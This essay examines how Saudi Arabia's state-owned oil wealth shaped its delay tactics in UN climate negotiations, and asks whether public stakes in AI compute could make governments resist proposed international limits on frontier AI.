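# State oil interests in climate negotiations as a precedent for public stakes in AI compute

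## Climate treaties, state oil companies and public stakes in AI

Governments own a large part of the world's oil and gas, and some of them, particularly Saudi Arabia and Russia, have spent three decades slowing or weakening international climate agreements. Governments have also begun to put public money into AI compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Some researchers and people inside AI companies want an international agreement to restrict the development of the most capable systems. If public ownership of oil made some governments resist climate limits, should we expect public ownership of AI compute to make governments resist limits on frontier AI?

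The climate talks offer a long record for checking whether owning a stake in an industry leads a government to resist limits on it, though the effect of ownership is hard to isolate. A petrostate (a state whose public revenue and exports depend heavily on oil and gas) usually owns an oil company, but it also needs the export income, and either fact could explain how its delegates behave. Countries whose oil industry is mostly private have also fought climate limits.

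### How the climate talks work

Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Any state can join. The convention contains principles but no emission targets. A lot of later argument has been about one of those principles, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country shares the problem but the developed countries, listed in the convention's Annex I, should take the lead. The members meet every year in a Conference of the Parties (COP), numbered from COP1 in 1995, and usually end by adopting a cover decision, the meeting's overarching political text.

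The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed at COP3 in 1997, introduced numerical targets. Industrialised countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of at least 5% from 1990 levels, and developing countries had no targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia stayed out of the second round of commitments (2013 to 2020). The Paris Agreement, from COP21 in 2015, moved away from this division between industrialised and developing countries. Every country now writes its own pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution", towards keeping warming well below 2°C.

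The early texts barely mention fossil fuels. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) identifies the cover decision of COP26 in 2021 as the first COP decision to call for action on coal and fossil fuel subsidies. At COP28 in 2023, the parties agreed on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in 2026, they agreed on many smaller items but not on a cover decision. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the summit as the longest COP in history.

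The parties decide by consensus, which means that no party raises a formal objection that the chair accepts as blocking. Because the chair has some discretion, Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* slightly overstates the rule when it says that any one of nearly 200 nations can block a decision. De Pryck and colleagues point out that the veto is also more useful to some countries than to others, because a poor country with a small delegation struggles to attend the parallel meetings, let alone hold out in all of them through the night.

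Small delegations are one reason countries negotiate in blocs. The Group of 77 (G77) is the largest coalition of developing countries in the talks. Saudi Arabia often speaks for the Arab Group, as Saudi negotiator Mohammad Ayoub did in Antalya. The Like-Minded Developing Countries are a smaller group, and many of its members still hold to the Annex I division and resist the idea that large emerging economies now owe more. Saudi Arabia belongs to all three, so a Saudi objection can be presented in the talks as the position of a much larger group.

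A separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses the science. Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, and negotiators then cite those summaries at the COPs. A delegation that wants weaker climate decisions therefore also has a reason to argue over the wording of the summaries.

### National oil companies

A national oil company is an oil and gas company that a government owns or controls, such as Saudi Aramco. The International Energy Agency estimates that these companies hold close to 60% of the world's oil and gas reserves and accounted for half of world production in 2024. They produce around 85% of the Middle East's oil and gas. Saudi Aramco and the National Iranian Oil Company together produce roughly as much as the seven Western majors, which include ExxonMobil, Shell and BP.

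Other counts are slightly higher. *The Hidden Half*, a study of 33 national oil companies, puts their share at 55% of production and two-thirds of known reserves. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Santa Marta* also puts their share of output at more than half and likely to rise. National oil companies therefore seem to account for half or a little more of production and a larger share of reserves. The reserves probably matter more for a climate treaty, since a treaty that works leaves some of them unsold.

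Ownership changes how oil interests reach climate negotiations. A private company has to persuade a government, whereas the owner of a national oil company is already a party to the convention. Private lobbying can still be powerful. De Pryck and colleagues recount how American industry groups lobbied negotiators to keep binding targets out of the 1992 convention, and they cite a count of 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP28. The presence of an oil lobby at the talks is therefore not, by itself, much evidence about ownership.

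### Obstruction and hard bargaining

Obstruction means taking part in a negotiation in order to prevent, delay or weaken its result. A hard bargainer, by contrast, wants an agreement and will sign if the others offer good enough terms. Concessions do not win over an obstructing party, because it does better with no agreement or an empty one. It still has good reason to attend, since its absence would leave the drafting to others.

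Nobody can observe the intention, and the conduct often looks the same, as it did at Antalya. The EU and its allies appeared to have stopped the cover decision, because they refused to endorse it. But Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU presidency, said that "some oil states" had hijacked the summit. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU's threat to walk out unless the text named the transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults.

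By the definition above, the EU looks like a hard bargainer, because there was wording that would have led it to sign. One night of talks cannot show whether the other side was obstructing. The evidence has to come from a pattern, such as objections that recur over many years, come up under unrelated agenda items and continue after concessions meant to address them.

Reputation is a poor substitute for that evidence. The Climate Action Network, a large network of civil-society organisations, has given "Fossil of the Day" awards to obstructive countries since the 1990s. At COP28 the recipients included Saudi Arabia, Russia, Norway, Japan, Brazil and the EU, and the award for the whole conference went to the United States. The network tends to pick countries it thinks it can embarrass, so the number of awards doesn't measure who obstructs most. De Pryck and colleagues likewise write that most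 major emitters have held positions that could qualify as obstructive.

They also sort obstruction by its target. Procedural obstruction targets the negotiating process. A delegation raises repeated points of order, seeks the posts that control the agenda, or refuses to move on one item until others give way on another. Substantive obstruction (their word is "substantial") targets scope and wording. A delegation tries to keep a subject off the agenda or to define it so narrowly that a decision on it changes little. At COP26, India and China objected to a "phaseout" of coal, and the final text used "phasedown" instead. The United States has for decades kept liability and compensation for climate damage out of the decision texts. In practice the two kinds mix, because procedural delays leave less time to improve the text. Saudi Arabia's delegates have used both for longer than almost anyone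 else.

### What limits on frontier AI could consist of

No treaty limits frontier AI at present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as being at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and adds that they depend on technical tools, such as reliable metering of computation on the chip, that are not yet good enough for governments to use. Fairly detailed treaty designs do exist, and they would restrict different things.

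One is a cap on training compute, the computation used to train a model, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. So that compliance can be checked, they would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. By their figures, the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. They concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that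 the political will for it does not yet exist.

A licensing threshold is milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let developers train above a set amount of compute if they pass audits of the model, their information security and their governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems, could pause development where the risk is unacceptable. Thresholds in the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Because better algorithms let the same compute produce a more capable model each year, most designs also provide for revising the threshold. One of the reviewed proposals has the parties meet at least yearly in Geneva to do this. As at the COPs, regular meetings give an unwilling government a new chance to obstruct every year.

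An agreed slowdown restricts the pace of development. The main published version is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Milder versions have come to be called "pacing". More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" in operation. The complaint is fair, because the definition doesn't specify what a government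 would have to measure.

Two recent proposals make the slowdown more concrete, and both affect what an owner of compute would lose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19% while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the chips stay in use. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. More than two dozen researchers have made a more drastic proposal, under which manufacturers would, for perhaps ten years, make only chips that can run existing models and not train new ones. Nautilus interviews two of them in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

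Neither of those is a treaty text, and in the United States the current debate is over domestic law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline of frontier AI legislation on 30 November 2026. The outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

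### From stake to outcome

For state ownership of an oil company to weaken a climate treaty, the stake must shape the state's negotiating position, that position must shape its tactics, and the tactics must succeed under the forum's rules. Any of these steps can fail.

A public stake is an asset that a government owns or finances and whose value a treaty would raise or lower. The direction of the effect is fairly plain for oil, but for compute it depends on the kind of limit. A government that has paid for data centres to train ever larger models would lose a good deal under the 10^24 cap. It might lose much less under a reallocation rule, because it could still rent out the chips to serve customers. If stakes drive governments' behaviour, their resistance should vary with the design of the limit, and a negotiator could in principle choose a design that provokes less resistance.

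A country's negotiating position is what its delegation is told to ask for. A stake in an industry can influence that position without deciding it. De Pryck and colleagues describe American obstruction receding when Barack Obama became president in 2009, and Donald Trump later taking the country out of the Paris Agreement. The United States was a large fossil fuel producer throughout, so the change must have come mostly from politics. A state-owned company may hold its government's position steadier than private firms do, or it may be just one more influence on the government. Which of these is true is an empirical question, and it is the weakest point in any quick argument from oil to AI.

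A government that dislikes a proposed limit may bargain in good faith, sign and collect side payments, stay away, or obstruct the negotiations. Obstruction makes most sense for a government that expects to lose under any agreement the other governments would find worth having.

How much these tactics achieve depends on the negotiating rules, and no one has yet set up a forum for AI. Climate negotiations require consensus among nearly 200 parties, so a determined minority can hold up an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose giving control to an Executive Council made up of the United States and China, which could admit other members later. They deliberately limit the number of parties that must consent to a change. A Gulf state with large data centres would have no veto in that council, whatever it owned. The United States and China would presumably each have one, so the concern would be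 their public stakes in AI.

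## How oil wealth owned by the state shapes its negotiating position

Saudi Arabia is the best-documented case of a government that owns its oil and resists climate limits. Its ownership shapes its negotiating position most obviously through the budget, but officials' careers and the value of time also matter.

### Oil money in the Saudi budget

*Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023), a paper for the Climate Social Science Network, puts oil and gas at half of Saudi GDP and 70% of export income. The GDP figure has probably fallen since. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound* (2026), non-oil activities reached a record 57.7% of GDP in 2026. The record is partly due to the war in the Gulf, which began with the US and Israeli strike on Iran in late February. Oil activities shrank 14.6% in the first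 nine months of the year, while non-oil activities grew only 1.8%.

The Saudi government depends on oil more than the Saudi economy does. In the first half of 2026 it collected 599.8 billion riyals, of which 329.8 billion, or 55%, came from oil, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Budget Records More than $90 Billion in Revenue in Second Quarter* (2026). Oil's share was about 56% in each of the previous two quarters, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts non-oil revenue growth in Q3* (2025) and Zawya.

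Saudi officials play down the kingdom's dependence on oil. In November 2026 the finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, described the kingdom as less exposed to oil shocks, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026) reported. The war in the Gulf gives his claim some support. The 2026 deficit will be about 245 billion riyals instead of the planned 165 billion, which The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026) links to disrupted oil exports. But revenue is forecast to reach 1.191 trillion riyals, above the 1.147 trillion in the original budget, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). The deficit grew because spending overshot by more than 120 billion. However, a war in the Gulf tends to raise the price of oil, while a climate treaty would probably lower it, so the kingdom's finances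 during the war are weak evidence of how they would hold up under a treaty.

Most of the oil money reaches the Saudi state through Aramco. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, it made $187.4 billion before income tax and zakat (an Islamic levy), which together came to $94.0 billion. It also paid $85.5 billion in dividends. The government directly owns 81.48% of the shares, so its portion was about $70 billion. Another 16% belongs to holders that include the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and its companies. The taxes and the government's direct dividends equal about 87% of pre-tax profit. That figure excludes royalties, which Aramco deducts as an operating cost before calculating profit.

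Ownership of the company accounts for only part of this. A government could charge a private oil company the same tax, and the tax was worth more than the dividends. Ownership adds about $70 billion in dividends and closer control of the business. The government also sets the country's maximum oil output, and Aramco warns investors that the government can change this limit at its sole discretion.

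The state's income also swings more than the oil price does. Aramco's average selling price fell by 14% in 2025, from $80.2 to $69.2 a barrel, while it produced slightly more oil and gas than the year before. Its dividends fell from $124 billion to $85 billion. Royalties fell by $13.1 billion because the average royalty rate went down along with the price. The government's total oil revenue dropped by 20%, according to Zawya. After a year like that, a finance ministry can see without any lobbying that a treaty to reduce oil demand would hurt its revenue.

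### The people in the delegation

Depledge and colleagues write that Ministry of Energy officials have always dominated the Saudi delegation to the climate talks, and that the ministry is close to Aramco. For example, the secretariat of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, listed senior negotiator Ayman Shasly as "international policies consultant" to the agency that oversees the Saudi petroleum industry. E&E News' *U.S. ‘love affair’ with Saudi Arabia delays climate action* described his attendance at an IPCC session to approve a scientific summary as unusual.

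Officials who already work on oil write Saudi Arabia's climate position, while in many countries the officials who do this also hear from farmers, insurers and environment ministries. Saudi Arabia has other interests at stake. Temperatures are rising, groundwater is falling, and in November 2009, weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, floods killed more than 100 people on the west coast. Michigan Public's *Saudi Arabia Tries To Stall Global Emissions Limits* quotes Mansour Almazroui, the head of a new climate centre at a university in Jeddah, who was trying to persuade Saudis that a hotter climate would matter to them. At Copenhagen, however, the country's longtime negotiator, Mohammad Al-Sabban, talked about the "sacrifices" that cutting emissions would require and questioned whether the science was sound enough to justify them.

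The effect of having energy officials lead the Saudi delegation is hard to judge, because they have led it throughout and there is no period under a different ministry to compare with. A government that depends on oil would probably send its oil experts to talks about oil anyway. Their leadership may do more to keep the Saudi position steady than to create it. A new US president could change the American delegation's position, as happened in 2009, but a change in the Saudi position would have to come from the energy ministry, which has the most to lose, or from the royal court above it.

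### What a year of delay is worth

A treaty that lowers the oil price costs an exporter money every year it is in force, so the exporter gains from each year of delay. Morten Flisnes, a researcher whom Depledge and colleagues quote, says of the Saudis that "the more they postpone, the more they earn".

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a country exports 7 million barrels of oil a day and a proposed treaty would lower the price by $5 a barrel. These are round numbers for the purpose of the example, not a forecast. The loss is:

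7,000,000 barrels × $5 × 365 days ≈ $12.8 billion a year

Delaying the treaty by one year saves the country $12.8 billion. For Saudi Arabia, that is about 48 billion riyals, or 4% of the revenue in its 2027 budget and a quarter of the planned deficit. If the treaty were phased in, the delay would save the same total, ignoring interest, but spread over the phase-in years.

A delegation costs almost nothing by comparison. If its objections had only a one-in-ten chance of delaying the treaty by a year, they would be worth about $1.3 billion on average. An exporter can therefore gain from the talks without ever defeating an agreement, which helps to explain why it would stay in them and contest procedural points that look trivial to everyone else. Depledge and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia joined the UNFCCC at the last moment that allowed it to take part in COP1. It ratified the Paris Agreement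 one day before the agreement came into force.

The example leaves out several things that would make delay less attractive. The country suffers climate damage too. Governments that wait longer may end up adopting harsher measures. And if drivers are switching to electric cars anyway, the price falls with or without a treaty, so a delay saves less. But a country that expects to leave some of its oil in the ground forever gains more than the $5 from delay, because each extra year lets it sell barrels it might otherwise never sell. Nobody outside the Saudi government knows how its officials weigh these things, though their behaviour suggests that they value delay highly. Western diplomats and watchdog groups told Michigan Public's reporter in 2009 that the Saudis expected an agreement eventually and wanted to put it off as long as possible.

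### Why the type of limit matters

Governments can reduce oil use by cutting demand, through carbon taxes, fuel standards or subsidies for electric cars. They can also cut supply, by capping extraction or refusing licences for new fields. Both approaches reduce emissions, but they differ in who gets the money.

A carbon tax in oil-importing countries raises the price drivers pay, so they buy less, and exporters have to accept a lower price to sell what they produce. The importers' treasuries collect the difference between the two prices. *A Strategic Trade and Environmental Policy Argument for the Kyoto Protocol* (Yu, 2001) analyses the protocol partly in these terms, as a possible way to extract oil rent from the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of mostly state-owned producers that coordinates output. Oil rent is the part of the price above the cost of production,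 where that cost includes a normal return on investment. A cap on supply instead makes oil scarcer, so buyers bid up the price and exporters keep the increase.

The illustrative exporter from the last section earns $490 million a day at $70 a barrel. If a demand limit lowers the price to $65, it earns $455 million a day, a loss of $12.8 billion a year. Suppose instead that all exporters agree to sell 5% less and the price rises to $75. The country then sells 6.65 million barrels a day for about $499 million. It earns $3.2 billion a year more than before the agreement, and it still owns the oil it didn't sell. It would break even if the price rose by about $3.70. The actual rise could well be larger, at least for a few years, because motorists and airlines are slow to cut back when fuel gets more expensive.

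How a cap on oil supply affects low-cost producers depends on how the parties divide it. If they ban new fields or let countries trade their quotas, expensive production tends to stop first, and countries with cheap existing fields sell their oil at a higher price. Saudi Arabia's oil is among the cheapest in the world to produce. But if the parties gave poorer countries the right to sell the last barrels, as some campaigners would like, Saudi Arabia could lose heavily under a supply cap too.

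The war is a rough real-world case, since it restricted exports without any agreement. Saudi oil revenue was 144.7 billion riyals in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report* (2026), and 185.1 billion in the second, when fighting disrupted shipments from the Gulf. The second-quarter figure was 22% higher than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia was better placed than its neighbours to profit from the shortage because a pipeline to the Red Sea let it export without using the Strait of Hormuz. Taxes and dividends also reach the treasury with some delay, so the quarterly figures don't track sales exactly. Still, they are consistent with the basic point that an exporter can sell less oil and earn more.

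A government can accept OPEC production quotas and fight a climate treaty in the same year. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, finds that Saudi delegates repeatedly raise "discrimination" against carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, which she reads as disapproval of any constraint on world oil consumption. She describes four Saudi aims: to preserve oil revenue, to obtain compensation for the effects of other countries' climate policies, to avoid commitments, and to acquire technology and the capacity to adapt. The more recent Saudi emphasis on carbon capture, which Depledge and colleagues describe, is consistent with the first aim, because capturing carbon dioxide from a power station reduces emissions without reducing the amount of fuel it burns.

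Limits on oil demand also divide developing countries. Most members of the G77 import oil and would gain from a lower price. Barnett (2008), in *The Worst of Friends*, argues that OPEC has influence in the group because the other members want unity, and that this influence has harmed most of them, partly by keeping them dependent on expensive oil imports.

### Forecasts of OPEC's losses under Kyoto

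OPEC brought its own forecasts to the Kyoto-era talks. In 1999 its director of research, Shokri Ghanem, said that carbon taxes strong enough to meet the Kyoto targets would reduce oil demand in the rich OECD countries by 6.5 million barrels a day by 2010. Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1999) reported that OPEC alone expected to lose $23 billion a year in export revenue.

*Will OPEC lose from the Kyoto Protocol?* (Barnett, Dessai and Webber, 2004) examined the assumptions behind this kind of forecast. The highest estimate it quoted for action by all the industrialised countries was a 13% loss of OPEC's oil revenue, from an economic model called G-Cubed. The IPCC's *Effect of mitigation on oil prices and oil exporters’ revenues*, part of its 2007 assessment, explains how the modellers reached that estimate. They assumed that the United States and Australia would take part, though neither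 had done so at that point. They also used a carbon dioxide tax and left out cheaper ways to comply, such as cutting other greenhouse gases or planting forests. The real losses would therefore have been smaller.

OPEC's own World Energy Model produced a larger loss, $63 billion a year or about 10% of GDP. That scenario assumes OPEC keeps pumping as much as it would have without the protocol while demand falls, creating a surplus that lowers the price. If OPEC cuts its output in line with demand, the loss falls to 2% of GDP. About four-fifths of the forecast loss therefore depends on the assumption that OPEC doesn't cut output. The IPCC adds that it is uncertain whether OPEC could use its market power this way, since other producers might fill the gap.

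The forecast losses by 2010 also varied widely between countries, from 3.3% of 1999 GDP for Qatar to 0.07% for Indonesia, which was then an OPEC member. If money drives the resistance, one would expect Indonesia to resist much less than Qatar.

The largest loss of OPEC revenue projected in the earlier literature was 25%, which the IPCC reported in its 2001 assessment. It came from a run of the G-Cubed model in which countries could not trade emission permits. The oil price in 2010 was 17% lower in that run, and permit trading reduced the fall to a little over 7%. In every study, OPEC's revenue still grew until at least 2020, only more slowly. The IPCC also noted that the price effects were smaller than the normal fluctuations of the previous thirty years. Aramco's 14% price drop in 2025, with no new treaty, was similar to the 17% fall in the worst Kyoto case.

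Kyoto is a poor guide to what an exporter would lose under a stronger agreement, because its targets were so modest. Awerbuch and Sauter, whose 2006 study the IPCC summarises, estimated that a 10% increase in the share of renewables in the world's electricity would lower the oil price by 3 to 10%. According to a later estimate, meeting the Paris Agreement's 2°C target could leave the fossil fuel industry with about $4 trillion in "stranded assets" (investments that have lost their economic value), far more than even OPEC's $63 billion a year.

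These forecasts were also bargaining tools. Barnett and colleagues describe them as a powerful influence in the talks, and say that OPEC used them to argue covertly for compensation under the heading of response measures, the UNFCCC's term for the economic effects of climate policy on other countries. By 2009 the oil producers were demanding $100–200 billion, according to Michigan Public. A country asking for compensation has an incentive to choose the model that predicts the largest loss, and Depledge and colleagues accuse Saudi Arabia of consistently exaggerating the cost of cutting emissions. The fear behind the figures may still have been sincere, but the figures can't be used to measure it.

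### Owners who cannot sell up

As a developing country, Saudi Arabia had no Kyoto target, but it objected anyway because it loses money when other countries cut emissions. Free riding, a common explanation for the failures of climate diplomacy, therefore fits Saudi Arabia badly. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions without paying for cuts itself, so it would have welcomed having no target.

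*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) builds a theory around cases like this. It counts capital, labour and natural resources as assets. Climate policy lowers the value of climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, while climate change lowers the value of climate-vulnerable ones, such as coastal property and fisheries. Owners push for policies that protect their assets, and those with more valuable assets have more political power. Passing a policy therefore weakens its opponents by making their assets worth less, whereas they keep their power if they block it.

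"Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change" calls politics "existential" when an asset is centrally important to its owner and the owner could lose it entirely. Most trade disputes are not like this, since the losers get somewhat lower wages or buy a different product. It also matters whether owners can get out. A bank can sell its oil shares within days, whereas an oil company's money is in reserves, rigs and refineries that have few other uses. The paper gives Saudi Arabia as an example of an owner that would find it hard to leave the business without a major loss. It interprets Saudi efforts to undermine the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming as an attempt to stop anyone from acting, since any action would devalue the country's main export.

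The theory explains more than a government's need for revenue does. A government short of revenue might sign a climate agreement in return for compensation. An owner facing the loss of its main asset would need very large payments and confidence that they would continue for decades. Colgan and colleagues doubt that governments can arrange this, because large transfers between states are difficult and no one can bind future generations. Green has since extended the argument in a book, and the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics* summarises her remedy, which is to use international tax, finance and trade institutions to create more owners of green assets and constrain fossil owners, instead of relying on climate treaties to persuade them.

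Colgan and colleagues offer the balance of assets only as a first approximation of whether a country will adopt climate policy, since institutions, culture and identity also have a large influence. Their example is Norway, which is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy.

### Diversification and the 2060 pledge

The theory makes a testable prediction that owners will change their position, or "flip", when the balance of their assets shifts from one kind to the other. Carmakers that had resisted climate policy began to support it once they expected to profit from electric vehicles. Saudi Arabia has been trying to diversify its economy since it adopted its Vision 2030 plan, and it has promised net-zero emissions by 2060. If the theory is right and the diversification is real, the Saudi position should be softening.

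Depledge and colleagues found in 2023 that Saudi Arabia had hardly shifted its negotiating strategy, and the fight over fossil fuel wording at Antalya in 2026 looked much like earlier ones. This counts against the theory that state oil wealth shapes a country's position only if Saudi assets have shifted away from oil. The usual statistic, the 57.7% figure, can't show whether they have, because it measures this year's economic activity. Oil can shrink as a share of GDP while the country owns as many unsold barrels as before, and a treaty would devalue those barrels.

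The non-oil economy also runs partly on oil money. Government spending and the PIF, which holds Aramco shares, support much of it. Fakti's *Saudi Arabia approves budget with a $50.7 billion deficit* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in 2026 the government reviewed its large Vision 2030 projects and cut funding for some, including The Line, a giant linear building in the desert, and the Mukaab in Riyadh. If a bad budget year can halt the projects meant to replace oil, those projects still depend on oil revenue.

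The net-zero pledge is an even weaker test. Countries count the emissions produced on their own territory, so emissions from Saudi petrol burned in Germany count towards Germany's total. Saudi Arabia could in principle reach net zero while exporting as much oil as it does now. The pledge is also short on detail, and Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, could not assess it. The group rated the country's plan under the Paris Agreement "critically insufficient". The 2023 *Production Gap Report* found no Saudi policy to support a managed wind-down of fossil fuels.

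The company's investments are more informative, because they cost money. Aramco spent $50.8 billion on capital projects in 2025, and it aims to raise its capacity to produce gas for sale by about 80% between 2021 and 2030. It also plans seven new renewable energy projects with partners and has put some money into AI computing. But it is still adding to the assets that a strong climate treaty would strand, and every new gas plant gives the government that owns most of the company another reason to want a weak treaty. An owner preparing to leave the business would presumably run its fields down and move the proceeds into assets that a treaty doesn't threaten, as Norway has done to some extent by saving its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund.

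## How Saudi Arabia has slowed climate talks

In the climate talks, the lack of a voting rule is what most helps an exporter that profits from every year of delay. A delegation can block a proposal without assembling a majority against it, by objecting until it outlasts the governments that want to go home with a result.

### The voting rule that governments never adopted

Most UN bodies look for consensus and vote when they can't find it. The climate convention left the details of decision-making to the Conference of the Parties (COP), which was supposed to adopt rules of procedure at its first session, in Berlin in 1995. Draft Rule 42, on voting, contained competing versions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Under one version, the parties could settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority as a last resort.

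Depledge and colleagues write that Saudi Arabia and its OPEC allies rejected any majority rule and demanded consensus on everything substantive. Because the parties also adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, any government that expected to lose votes could block the rule that would have allowed voting. Every COP since has applied the draft rules except for Rule 42, the voting rule. Climate decisions therefore require consensus by default, because the parties have no agreed way to vote.

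Chemnick (2018), in *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*, describes how the Saudis came to notice the rule. Farhana Yamin, a veteran of the talks, was helping island nations with a proposal for stronger action. She mentioned at a briefing that it would pass more easily if the parties gave up consensus. Few delegates had read the draft rule, but some Saudi delegates were in the room, and they later insisted on consensus. "I wish I hadn't said anything at all that day," Yamin told Chemnick. She thinks the Saudis would have worked it out eventually, which seems likely, since their delegation came from a ministry used to bargaining within OPEC.

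Consensus is looser than unanimity because it does not require every party to agree. The chair proposes a decision and brings down the gavel if nobody objects, so a government can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent. Chairs have occasionally used their discretion to disregard an objection. At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final package, which it considered far too weak. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who presided, declared it adopted anyway, reasoning that consensus does not give one country a veto.

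No written rule sets how many objectors it takes to stop a decision. Depledge and colleagues suggest that two or three countries can do it in practice, but the number probably depends on which countries they are. Bolivia was the only country to object in Cancún, and the president overruled it. A president who overruled Saudi Arabia might face opposition from the whole Arab Group on the next item, where she would need its cooperation. Bolivia also wanted more climate action, so this best-known use of the president's discretion did not restrain the governments that wanted less.

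The missing rule most helps the government that is least worried about the talks failing. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who once worked for the UN climate secretariat, told Chemnick that a delegation "quite happy to walk away" has tremendous influence over a negotiation. A small island state and an oil exporter have the same formal power to object, but if the island state rejects a weak text it may get no text at all, which is worse for it, while the exporter loses little.

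### Agendas and procedure

A COP is scheduled to last two weeks, and negotiators work in many rooms at once, so time is scarce. The parties must first agree on an agenda. A subject that isn't on it usually has no meeting room, no one to chair the discussion and no draft text.

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the Saudi delegation argued that the presidency's cover decision was not on the agenda, so nobody could discuss it. This had some basis in the rules, because a cover decision often has no agenda item of its own. But the parties had negotiated such texts at earlier COPs, and they adopted this one too. Making the argument took little effort, and the presidency had to spend time answering it near the end of the meeting.

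Saudi delegates also object that meetings are running late, that two meetings overlap, or that a document exists only in English. They question whether a paper has the right status to be a basis for negotiation. When the pandemic stopped governments from meeting in person in 2020, Saudi Arabia was among the first to rule out negotiating online.

Many of these complaints are true. A delegation of three people can't attend four meetings at once, and delegates who work in Arabic or French are at a disadvantage with an English draft at two in the morning. Depledge and colleagues concede that other countries insist on proper procedure too, but they say that Saudi Arabia does so opportunistically, to stop progress, and that it gains support in the G77 by presenting itself as a defender of small delegations. A single objection won't show whether the delegation wants fair procedure or delay. Comparing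 its complaints about late meetings on subjects it dislikes with those on subjects it cares about would be more telling, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Under draft Rule 16, an item that the parties fail to finish goes on the agenda of the next session. A delegation that uses up this year's time on an item therefore only postpones it, but the others have to start again months later, often with different people.

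Saudi negotiators sometimes block proposals without making a procedural argument. Observers told Depledge and colleagues that heads of the delegation have frequently blocked whole texts without giving a reason, and that negotiators have blocked an issue and then left the room. They have used this approach on aviation and shipping, which both burn a lot of oil. They have stopped proposals for technical studies and for workshops, which commit nobody to anything except learning more, and have even objected to the UN's own aviation and shipping agencies speaking at climate meetings.

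### Parallel progress

The most distinctive Saudi tactic is to make progress on one agenda item conditional on progress on another, usually one that most governments find unacceptable. Negotiators call this "parallel progress" or, less politely, hostage-taking. Suraje Dessai, in a 2004 report on OPEC for the World Wildlife Fund, summarised the Saudi argument as "we cannot have progress on one issue without having progress on another issue".

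Suppose most governments want a decision on emission reporting, which Saudi Arabia dislikes, and Saudi Arabia wants a decision on compensation, which most governments dislike. If Saudi Arabia can make each decision depend on the other, either both pass and it gets compensation in return for the reporting rules, or neither passes and the reporting rules fail. Saudi Arabia can accept either result. The tactic fails only if the other governments reject the link, which is hard to do when decisions require consensus.

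Before the 1997 conference that produced the Kyoto Protocol, Saudi Arabia proposed compensating developing countries that depend on fossil fuels, and Chemnick writes that it threatened to block the protocol. The parties did not adopt the compensation proposals, but the final text committed them to look for ways to "minimize" adverse economic effects on such countries. Saudi delegates have returned to that commitment ever since.

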